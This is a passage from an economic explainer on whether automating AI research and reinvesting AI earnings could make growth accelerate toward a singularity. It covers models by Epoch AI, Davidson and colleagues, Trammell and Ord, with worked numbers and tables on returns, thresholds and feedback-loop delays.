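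Epoch AI illustrates this with an economy in which AI makes only chips. Half the chips train models and half run them, no chip wears out, and all output goes into new chips. With c = 1 and both K and T starting at 1, the stock of chips initially grows at a rate of 50 percent a year. It doubles after 1.05 years, doubles again after another 0.65 years, and becomes infinite 3.14 years from the start. This is the rising-R case from the first table.

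In practice, returns could not keep increasing forever. Developers can trade training costs against running costs only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten. Epoch AI shows that returns can increase without a wider range as long as training and running grow together, but more training eventually stops improving the model at a given task. At best, the argument supports acceleration for some number of doublings.

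Data could also make returns increase. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), more data lets machines do more tasks, and more machines make those tasks profitable. Either effect alone gives finite growth, but together they can make output infinite at a finite date. This result depends on data continuing to extend automation until machines can work with almost no human labor, which is the difficult part of the problem.

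### Do falling prices cancel the gain?

Quadrupling output quadruples revenue only if prices stay the same, and Epoch AI leaves out price changes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines sales of AI models through Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price buyers paid per token, the short piece of text companies charge for, stayed roughly constant in 2025 because buyers moved to better models.

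To find out how buyers respond to price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open-source model. A company that charged 1 percent less sold about 1.1 percent more tokens. Some of those extra sales came from competitors' customers, so sales would rise less if every company cut its price. They conclude that in the short run, lower prices probably don't raise total spending.

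The reinvestment loop would require a much stronger response than that. If twice the chips give four times the output, revenue per chip rises only if the price falls by less than half. Buyers would have to buy over 2 percent more for every 1 percent cut in price. If they bought only 1.1 percent more, quadrupling output would cut the price by 72 percent and raise revenue by 13 percent. Revenue per chip would fall by 43 percent, so adding chips would bring decreasing returns in revenue despite increasing returns in output.

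This calculation is probably too pessimistic over longer periods. Demirer and colleagues measured responses to day-to-day price differences, and firms can take much longer to decide what to use AI for. It also counts a better model as just more of the old one, although a better model may do jobs that no number of weaker copies could. And if agents and robots could make everything, their owners could use the extra output directly to build more of them. As 80,000 Hours points out, the problem of running out of uses for AI would then mostly disappear.

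Competition could still take away much of what owners earn. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the cost of training a model at $1 million to $400 million, which a developer has to spend before selling anything. Once a model is open-source, rivals can run it without paying that cost. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies selling access to some open-source models, at prices about 90 percent below those of comparable closed models. Closed models still had over 70 percent of the tokens, so developers can charge for quality that rivals don't match. But if rivals catch up quickly, developers have a harder time recovering the cost of training, and owners have less to reinvest.

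The recent growth of leading AI companies doesn't show that the loop would accelerate with technology fixed. These companies have expanded their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, and 80,000 Hours thinks this means increasing returns are already visible. But its article also estimates that software became more than three times as efficient each year, which alone could explain why revenue per unit of computing power rose.

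### What owners would have to buy

80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop between chips and AI workers. A chip costs about $2 an hour to run, but it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job. Companies would invest trillions of dollars in making chips and use their AI workers to speed up production. The new chips would run more and better AI workers, whose earnings would pay for still more chips.

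At $20 an hour, a chip that runs all year brings in about $175,000. Suppose the chip and its share of a data centre cost $50,000. Ignoring running costs, R is then 3.5. If half the earnings were reinvested, the stock of chips would grow by about 155 percent a year. At $2 an hour, R is 0.35 and the stock would slowly shrink. The loop depends on hourly revenue staying well above cost, but the $20 reflects what human workers earn now, while they are scarce. More chips would compete for the same office work and push that price down.

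If agents could work only on computers, 80,000 Hours expects that an additional chip would eventually earn less than it costs, because people might already have 100 experts checking every small decision. Robots would extend the loop to physical work, including building the factories that make chips and robots. The article cites Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that, in a standard growth model, general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year. It also suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if companies converted the factories. This estimate assumes that someone has already designed a robot able to do the work.

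Power could become scarce sooner than chips. AI data centres use about 1 percent of electricity, according to 80,000 Hours. If their use doubled every year, they would need more than today's entire supply after seven years. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, but owners have to pay for solar panels, cables and batteries before they can use it. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that producers find it hard to replace energy with other inputs at short notice but much easier given time, so a shortage would hurt most when agents were multiplying fastest.

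### Rising prices and interest rates

A single firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but prices rise when every firm tries to double its stock at once. If the price of agent capital doubled and agents earned no more than before, R would fall from 1 to 0.5 and growth would drop from 30 percent a year to 5 percent. Growth would stop if the price reached two and a half times its original level.

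More expensive electricity also reduces R, because it raises the cost of running agents. Suppose a dollar of agent capital brings in $1.20 a year and uses 20 cents of power. If the price of power tripled, R would fall from 1 to 0.6, and growth would fall from 30 percent to 10 percent.

Part of this loss is a transfer. Chip makers and power companies receive the higher prices and can use the money to expand, which would later bring prices down again. How soon depends on how long new plants take to build. The economy loses permanently only to the extent that each further chip or power station takes more labour, machinery or materials to produce. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of an economy going through AI automation, includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could limit how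 fast computing power grows.

Firms can grow faster than their own earnings allow by borrowing. With R = 1 and d = 0.2, equipment earns 80 cents a year per dollar after depreciation. If a firm borrows the dollar at 10 percent interest, it keeps 70 cents a year, and at 60 percent it keeps 20. AI firms could borrow at low interest rates while they were a small part of the economy. But as they grew, they would compete for the same savings until interest rates rose to match what equipment earns. Further borrowing would then add nothing to profits, and growth would depend on how much the whole economy was willing to save.

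High interest rates reward saving, but they also make savers richer in the future, which gives them a reason to spend more now. In the equation that Trammell and Korinek use for savers, consumption grows at a yearly rate of

(interest rate − impatience) / η

Impatience is how much people discount the future each year, and η (eta) is how strongly they prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. The table uses an interest rate of 80 percent and impatience of 2 percent.

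| η | Share of earnings that owners reinvest | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 78% |
| 2 | 59% | 39% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |

The machines are equally productive in all three rows, so how fast the economy grows, and whether growth is explosive, depends entirely on how willing people are to delay consumption.

### Whose savings pay for the agents?

Savings might also run short because agents replace workers, who currently do some of the saving. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can continue without workers' savings, a point they call "breakaway".

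In the earlier example of an economy with an output of $100, workers receive $60 and save a tenth ($6), while owners receive $40 and save three fifths ($24). If maintaining the machines and continuing to automate costs $30 a year, automation depends on the workers' $6. Replacing workers too quickly could therefore leave automation short of money. If owners' income rises to $50, they save $30 and can finance everything themselves.

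In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation can bring breakaway closer even if it makes the economy less productive. If output in the example fell to $95 but owners received $52 of it, their savings would rise to $31.20. The model assumes that owners and workers each save a fixed share of their income, which may not hold during such a large change. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages, but they also cite models in which retirees own most of the capital and spend it.

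Breakaway requires owners' savings to keep covering the cost of automation. That could happen in an economy growing at a steady 3 percent a year, so breakaway doesn't by itself mean that growth will accelerate.

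## When would research and reinvestment together make growth accelerate without end?

If technology stays fixed, owners who reinvest what their agents earn can expect steady growth at best, unless adding chips makes every chip more productive. Research can raise productivity year after year, but new ideas get harder to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues model research and reinvestment together and derive the condition under which growth accelerates until output becomes infinite. They use "explosive growth" to mean a growth rate that keeps rising, not one above 30 percent.

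### Software research and chip research

The amount of work that agents can do is

AI labour = number of chips × quality of each chip × efficiency of the software

Doubling any one of these doubles AI labour.

Suppose that agents do all software research, the chips stay the same, and the returns to software research are 0.7. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, software eventually becomes 0.7 percent more efficient, so the same chips supply 0.7 percent more AI labour. That improves software by a further 0.49 percent, then 0.34 percent, and so on. Including the first 1 percent, the increases in AI labour add up to only about 3.3 percent, so diminishing returns prevent a singularity even though agents do all the research.

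Now suppose that agents also do all the research on chips, where the returns are 0.5, and that owners replace their old chips with better ones. The gains from chip research alone would fade even sooner than those from software research. But with both, each extra 1 percent of AI labour leads to a further 0.7 percent from better software and 0.5 percent from better chips. The first round therefore adds 1.2 percent, the second 1.44 percent and the third 1.73 percent.

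Better chips let more agents work on software, and better software makes those agents more productive at designing chips. Economists call these effects of one field on another spillovers. Because of them, growth that would fade in each field alone can accelerate in both together if their returns add up to more than 1.

If agents do only part of the research, the feedback is proportionally weaker. When agents do 20 percent of the work in chip research, for example, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort there by 0.2 percent.

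### Output that pays for chips

The number of chips can grow too, because owners buy chips with output. If they always spend the same share of output on chips, 1 percent more output buys 1 percent more chips and so adds 1 percent to AI labour.

Agents raise output partly by working in production. Suppose they do a share fY of the work that people used to do there. One percent more AI labour then raises the total labour in production by fY percent. Labour's share of income is 0.6, so output at first rises by 0.6 × fY percent. But some of the extra output is invested in ordinary machines and buildings, which raise output again, until capital has grown in proportion to output. The final percentage increase, y, is the sum of 0.4 × y from capital and 0.6 × fY from labour, so y equals fY.

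Agents can also raise output through research on everything other than AI, such as medicines or farming methods. If they do a share fA of that research and its returns are rA, 1 percent more AI labour eventually improves general technology by rA × fA percent. Investment in machines also magnifies this gain, so output eventually rises by rA × fA percent divided by labour's share.

Adding up all the ways in which AI labour leads to more AI labour gives the condition for endless acceleration:

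fY + rS × fS + rH × fH + rA × fA / (1 − α) > 1

The four f terms are the shares of human work that agents take over in production (fY), software research (fS), chip research (fH) and other research (fA). The r terms are the returns to each kind of research. Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share. (In the production function used by Erdil and Besiroglu, α stood for labour's exponent.)

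The left side is the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in AI labour in this round eventually raises AI labour in the next. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the same idea in terms of money: growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. The savings rate and the number of researchers don't appear in the condition. They affect how fast the economy grows, but not whether growth eventually accelerates.

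### How much automation is enough?

Davidson and colleagues set rS at 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6. The values for chips and general technology match the evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find, since 5 is 1/0.2 and 0.32 is 1/3.1, where 0.2 and 3.1 are the estimates of β for chips and for the US economy. The condition then gives these thresholds:

| Where agents do the work | Contribution if they do all of it | Share of the work that reaches the threshold |
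|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.53 | not reachable alone |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Growth would be steady at exactly the threshold, so acceleration needs slightly more automation than the table gives. Chip research supplies two thirds of the total in the last row. Davidson and colleagues say in their column that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in production. The values above give a factor of five over production and about nine over other research.

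The 13 percent threshold refers to work that agents are actually doing throughout the economy, in factories and hospitals as well as laboratories. If agents could do the work in a test but few firms had adopted them, the economy would still be well below the threshold. In the model, buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task. If agents took over 13 percent of people's work, the agents' owners would therefore receive about 13 percent of what workers now earn, or 8 percent of all income.

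Each increase in automation has a larger effect as the economy approaches the threshold, because each round of feedback loses less strength. If agents do 4 percent of the work everywhere, an initial 1 percent increase in AI labour eventually becomes 1.4 percent. At 8 percent automation it becomes 2.5 percent, and at 12 percent it becomes more than 10 percent. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate. In this model, world growth could rise to 6 percent a year, which would be extraordinary by recent standards, and then stay at that rate.

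### A singularity within six years

In a simulation of the model, agents take over all software research and 5 percent of the work everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. The sum is 1.33, of which software research contributes 1, chip research 0.25, production 0.05 and other research just under 0.03. Without the 5 percent, the sum would be exactly 1 and there would be no singularity.

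In the simulation, automation happens suddenly and gives software research a large new workforce at once. This speeds up progress from the start and makes the singularity arrive sooner. In practice, companies hand over work gradually. The simulated economy also invests at rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. With less investment, it would take longer to build up the chips that agents run on.

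The simulation extrapolates software progress from recent trends. The column reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. But companies were adding both researchers and chips during those years, so the trend doesn't show what agents would achieve by themselves.

Tasks in the simulation also substitute for one another easily enough that human work never becomes a bottleneck. In an extension of the model, growth can still explode even with slow tasks if automation spreads fast enough. Davidson and colleagues call the six-year result an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It shows how fast the loops could run under favourable conditions, but it is a poor basis for predicting a date.

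### The threshold doesn't set a date

An economy can pass the threshold and still take a very long time to accelerate noticeably. Davidson and colleagues say that if the feedback is only just strong enough, output may take many decades to become infinite.

Software research alone gives a simple example. Suppose that agents do all of it on a fixed set of chips and don't duplicate each other's work. If software efficiency initially grows at a yearly rate g, and the returns r are above 1, the singularity comes after

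r / ((r − 1) × g)

years. In the table, efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in one year, and pace means the rate of progress compared with the start.

| Returns to software research | Pace after two years | Years until progress is ten times as fast | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.78 times | never | never |
| 1 | 1 times | never | never |
| 1.01 | 1.01 times | 131 | 146 |
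| 1.07 | 1.10 times | 20 | 22 |
| 1.26 | 1.40 times | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 1.89 | 2.9 times | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The last four rows all meet the condition for endless acceleration, but their dates range from three years away to nearly a century and a half away. After two years, an observer could hardly tell returns of 1.01 from returns of exactly 1. Doubling g would halve every waiting time. Delays within the loop, such as the time to train a model, would make the dates later.

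These dates apply only to software. In the full model, software can reach its own threshold while agents do too little work elsewhere for output to grow much faster.

### How strong are the returns to software research?

The returns of 0.83, 1.07, 1.26 and 1.89 in the table are all published estimates, so the evidence doesn't settle whether software research can sustain its own acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimated returns for several areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Erdil and colleagues estimated them for computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a newer estimate and compares it with the earlier ones.

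| Source | Technology | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Several measures combined | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which they give as 1.2 to 1.9, as evidence that progress could accelerate radically after full automation. They calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half. Reaching that pace so soon would require a faster start than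 the one in the table of dates.

Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments. An estimate of returns divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and both are hard to measure. The estimate of 1.07 comes from efficiency growth of 0.92 and research growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. This means AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research workforce grew about 2.4-fold.

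The research figure is a count of staff at AI companies. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The most relevant one measures how much less computing power models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and it comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. If the true rate were half of 0.92, the returns would be only 0.53.

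*Efficiency vs Capability* draws 200,000 combinations of plausible values to see how much the uncertainty matters. Software research sustains its own acceleration in 49 percent of them. This requires both agents' efficiency and the share of research tasks they can do to grow fast enough, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. The values come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so the 49 percent isn't a probability, but it does show that small changes in the values can change the answer. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

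Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and past progress came from a period when companies were adding chips as well as people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If research labour can easily replace experiments, returns above 1 are enough to sustain acceleration, as before. In an intermediate case, returns must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research input, which is 1.67 if that share is 60 percent. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, software can't sustain its own acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

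Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion isn't possible. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might get better at it. Reinvestment also eases the problem, because a growing economy can buy more chips for experiments, although factories would have to make those chips before the loop could continue.

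Uncertainty about software affects some of Davidson and colleagues' results much more than others. If rS were below 0.67, their simulated economy would no longer meet the condition for a singularity. But the 13 percent threshold depends mainly on chip research, so it would rise only to 14 percent if rS were 0.45 and fall to 11 percent if rS were 2.52.

### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask whether software research, chip research and chip production would each keep accelerating once AI had fully automated it. They consider the three separately in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought.

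| Feedback loop | Returns | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| AI designs better chips | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| AI and robots make more chips | robustly above 1 | about 80% |
| Software and chip design together | | about 75% |
| All three together | | about 90% |

These are rough judgements about what is technically possible. They assume full automation and leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so they aren't estimates of how likely acceleration is overall.

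MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that doubling AI and robots in general would more than double output, and the case for chip production is the same. Scarce materials could cancel this advantage if each tonne took more and more work to extract, but in the past innovation has more than made up for this.

As in the model by Davidson, Halperin and their colleagues, the returns from different loops add together, so a combination can accelerate even if none of its parts would alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill are still fairly cautious about combinations. They give the first two loops together a 75 percent chance of accelerating, although the chance that at least one does so by itself would already be 82.5 percent if the two were independent. Their estimate is lower because they expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. For example, all three loops would be weaker if extra intelligence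 turned out to be of little help in research. The note's agreement with the economic model isn't independent evidence, since Davidson worked on both and the note draws on an early version of the model's mathematics.

The note also provides a check on the high returns to chip research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from about 5, as the model does, but this figure counts every input to chip research, including equipment. If thinking and design make up 60 percent of the inputs, the returns to AI labour fall to about 3. They then double this to about 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and reduce it to about 4 because easy discoveries run out. They still consider returns above 1 likely, but some experts think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

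| Returns to chip research | Threshold if agents do the same share of work everywhere | Threshold if agents work only in chip research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 4 | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |

Lower returns raise the thresholds but don't make them unreachable. However, the condition assumes constant returns, and returns would fall near a physical limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect any accelerating growth to be only part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens once the returns drop below 1. So although the equations allow acceleration without end, in practice the loops could at most sustain it until they came close to such limits.

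### If ideas don't get harder to find

All of these calculations assume that progress slows because ideas get harder to find. Economists have another explanation, which is the basis of second-wave endogenous growth models. As the number of researchers grows, they spread out over more products, so the number working on each stays the same. Adding researchers then increases the variety of products, but each product keeps improving at the same steady rate.

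The findings of Bloom and colleagues on individual products seem to rule this out, but Trammell describes a reply by other economists in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. When a product becomes too hard to improve, firms may replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. Studies of the old product would then find falling research productivity, even if ideas remained as easy to find as before in the economy as a whole.

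Trammell thinks growing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the slowdown in progress per researcher. He also found that almost all of the rival models, taken literally, have the odd implication that the economy could produce infinite output in almost no time by quickly abandoning most of its products. If a fixed number of researchers per product makes products improve exponentially, then concentrating the same researchers on ever fewer products would make the remaining ones improve faster and faster. The models also assume that a large enough quantity of old products can make up for less variety.

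He sees two ways to make sense of this, with opposite implications for AI. One is that adding researchers to a product quickly stops helping. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If each product could improve by at most 2 percent a year, no number of agents could make it improve faster. A fully automated economy could still use its robots to build more robots, and the rate at which they multiplied would rise by 2 percent a year. Growth that started at 30 percent a year would reach 60 percent after 35 years.

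In this case, growth would accelerate forever without reaching a singularity, which is the milder kind of superexponential growth that Ord describes. Research and reinvestment would still speed each other up, but the growth rate could take decades to double. The sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition wouldn't apply, because their model assumes that extra AI labour keeps speeding up research.

The other possibility is that firms have wasted enormous research effort on product variety, because each needs its own patent or trade secret to make a profit. The economy could then have grown hyperbolically all along by concentrating on fewer products. Automated researchers could achieve this by coordinating better than firms do, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this possibility much less plausible, and some country or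 large company would very likely have discovered such a valuable strategy by now.

### Data and machines

Machines can also improve without research. In *Data-Driven Automation*, they improve because ordinary production creates data from which AI can learn. People's work creates data too, so workers help train the machines that replace them. Each additional piece of data helps less than the last, but data never wears out.

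Neither data nor machines can produce runaway growth alone. Suppose the number of machines is fixed and their productivity rises with the square root of the data. Output then creates more data, which raises output again, but in the long run output grows only linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If machines can accumulate but data can't, the machines' productivity eventually stops improving and growth is at most steady.

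With a fixed stock of machines, automation also becomes very slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes several times as long as the one before. For example, if people's share fell by half between year 10 and year 40, it would not halve again until year 160. People keep these tasks because machines and computing power earn more elsewhere, even where machines could already do the work.

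When owners can also invest in more machines, the economy reaches a singularity. The reason is easiest to see in terms of the earlier formula for reinvestment, s × R − d, where R is what a dollar of capital earns in a year. More production creates more data, and more data raises R, so that

R = Y^ω

where Y is output relative to its starting level. Any ω (omega) above zero makes the growth rate keep rising. With the same starting values as before, half of earnings reinvested, R at 1 and a fifth of the capital wearing out each year, output would become infinite after about 23 years if ω were 0.1. If ω were 0.01, it would take about 250 years. The model proves that a singularity exists under its assumptions, but it gives no estimate of when one would happen.

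The result holds even without automated researchers and even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But it does require machines to keep getting more productive in every task, by a similar percentage each time the data double. That is more plausible for driving, where each trip produces useful recordings, than for rare surgery or negotiations in which every case is different. Data can also lose value when products and working methods change.

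When data are unevenly spread, strengthening the feedback loop in one part of the economy can delay the start of automation in the rest, even though that part grows faster. *Data-Driven Automation* gives the example of a core of data-rich tasks, such as software, whose data are of little use for automating the wider economy. As the core improves, machines and computing power become more valuable there, so owners have less reason to use them elsewhere.

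## How short can one turn of the loop become?

Davidson and colleagues derive their condition for endless acceleration by assuming that each improvement immediately starts to speed up the next. In practice there is a delay, because a company has to finish training a model before the model can help design its successor, and a chip factory has to be built before it can make chips.

Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time a feedback loop takes to go round once. He borrows it from the study of populations, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born.

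Very short delays in a feedback loop hardly matter. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to arrive. People often can't hear the steps, and a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. But one turn of an AI research loop can take months or years, and a delay that long changes what kinds of growth are possible.

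### Why a fixed delay rules out a singularity

Let A(n) be the level of technology after n turns of the loop. Each turn adds an amount, f, that depends on the level already reached:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose A starts at 1 and its gain is the square of its current level. In a continuous model, A rises at a rate of A² per year and becomes infinite after exactly one year. If each turn takes a year instead, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

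A larger gain per turn wouldn't change that. If every turn takes the same time, only a finite number of turns fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

### What a singularity requires

For a singularity, the turns have to shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first turn takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all the turns together take ten years. But if the second turn takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit even though the turns shrink towards zero, so only a finite number fit into any finite period. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years.

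The gains can shrink from turn to turn, but their sum must grow without limit. A loop that adds 1 in its first turn, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on will eventually pass any level. If each gain is instead half the previous one, the loop never gets more than 2 above its starting level.

Ord's theorem combines the two requirements. Technology becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, the lengths of the turns have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. With T(n) for the length of turn n and ΔA(n) for its gain, there is a singularity exactly when

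Σ T(n) < ∞ and Σ ΔA(n) = ∞

Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. A loop whose turn n takes 1/n years has no singularity, even though each turn multiplies A by 2^A. A loop whose turn n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, does have a singularity, even though turn n adds just 1/n to A.

However, the loop without a singularity grows far faster on any timescale that people would care about. If A starts at 1 in both loops, then after a little over two years it has 620 digits in that loop and is about 3 in the other, which reaches its singularity after about 101 years. We can therefore infer very little about how much will happen in the next decade from whether an equation has a singularity.

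### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually track doubling time, which depends on both the length of a turn and its gain:

doubling time = T(n) / log2(A(n) / A(n−1))

A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time can also fall towards zero while generation time stays the same. In the example with one-year turns and squared gains, A takes 12 months to double during the first turn, an average of 2.2 months during the fourth and 1.1 months during the fifth.

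Growth with falling doubling times is superexponential, but it is not necessarily heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of an AI system whose measured ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, ability would rise about 310-fold in the first year but would never become infinite. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

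### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind of feedback in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, human researchers double the speed of computers in 24 months, and AI researchers then take over. Each time computer speed doubles, the AI researchers running on them work twice as fast and complete the next doubling in half the time. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, which adds up to 48 months.

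The last column of the table adds a minimum of 3 months per doubling. Computing speed starts at 1.

| Months from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a 3-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | | 512 |
| 72 | | 8,192 |

The two columns are identical for 45 months. After that, computers with the 3-month minimum become 16 times as fast each year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

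The minimum turn length rules out infinite speed. In this example it also stops growth from accelerating, because every turn doubles speed. If later turns tripled or quadrupled speed, growth would keep accelerating even with turns of a fixed length.

Even if a turn of the loop has a minimum length, growth could be enormous. If GWP rose 16-fold a year, growth would be 1,500 percent, fifty times the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. If each turn doubles output, growth stays below that threshold only if a turn takes more than about 2.6 years. Ord warns that AI research running at a steady ten times its present speed would already be dangerous.

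He expects an accelerating loop to go through several phases. Technology first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as agents take over and turns get shorter. This runaway phase ends when turns can't get any shorter, and growth settles at a steady exponential rate much faster than the first. Finally, growth levels off as technology approaches some limit.

### How long does a turn take now?

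A feedback loop can run through anything that makes the next generation of agents better or more numerous. The times in the table come from Ord, except those for experiments and construction, which come from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

| What agents would improve | Time for one turn |
|---|---|
| The software around a finished model | seconds |
| A research idea that needs an AI experiment | often days |
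| The way a company trains its next model | months |
| The stock of factories and power stations | one to three years, ignoring permits |
| The machines that print the most advanced chips | decades |

In the fastest loop, which is also one of the narrowest, an agent can rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, then use the new version to rewrite it again. Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly because the model itself stays the same. After that, further progress depends on a slower loop.

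Agents could shorten the training of models by writing the code sooner, choosing better experiments and finding methods that need less computation. The next generation of models would then arrive earlier, and the one after that would take even less time. Ord still expects the time per generation to reach a minimum eventually.

For chips, the length of a turn depends on whether agents improve the design or the manufacturing process. A better design can be made for an existing factory, and much of the design work is done on computers, where agents are fast. A better process may require new machines and materials. The decades in the table are Ord's estimate for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest chip patterns. Agents could do the calculations for such a project in far less time, but engineers or robots would still have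 to build the machines and get them to work reliably.

Clinical trials are harder to shorten, because researchers have to wait to see how a treatment affects people. Fixed procedures add to the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. This may be because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

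In some fields, agents could replace slow experiments with computation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it produced in one year what would have taken laboratory methods 80. They also expect agents to put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the most useful experiments. Each experiment would take as long as before, but researchers might need fewer of them. Computation wouldn't help much where nobody can simulate the process accurately, as is often the case for a new drug in the human body.

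### More agents or faster agents?

A company can speed up research by running more agents at once or by making each agent think faster. More agents don't help with steps that have to follow one another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard growth models overlook this. In those models, the exponent λ in the ideas production function makes additional researchers less useful, but every doubling of their number still speeds up progress by the same percentage. At λ = 0.75, progress speeds up by 68 percent whether the number rises from ten to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion. The models therefore imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

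Trammell thinks instead that today's tools limit how much research effort is useful, but that better tools can raise the limit. For example, engineers improving a robot factory may need several rounds of changes and tests, but an accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

He calls anything that helps researchers divide up work and recombine the results parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort is either the total effort available or the amount that parallelization technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. Full automation of research then has three possible outcomes:

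| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as in the standard models |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | It accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support exponential growth | It may rise to a higher rate but doesn't keep accelerating |

This weakens the case for acceleration based on the measured returns to software research. If the returns are below 1, software research on a fixed set of chips still can't sustain its own acceleration. If they are above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much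 progress they make in a fixed time.

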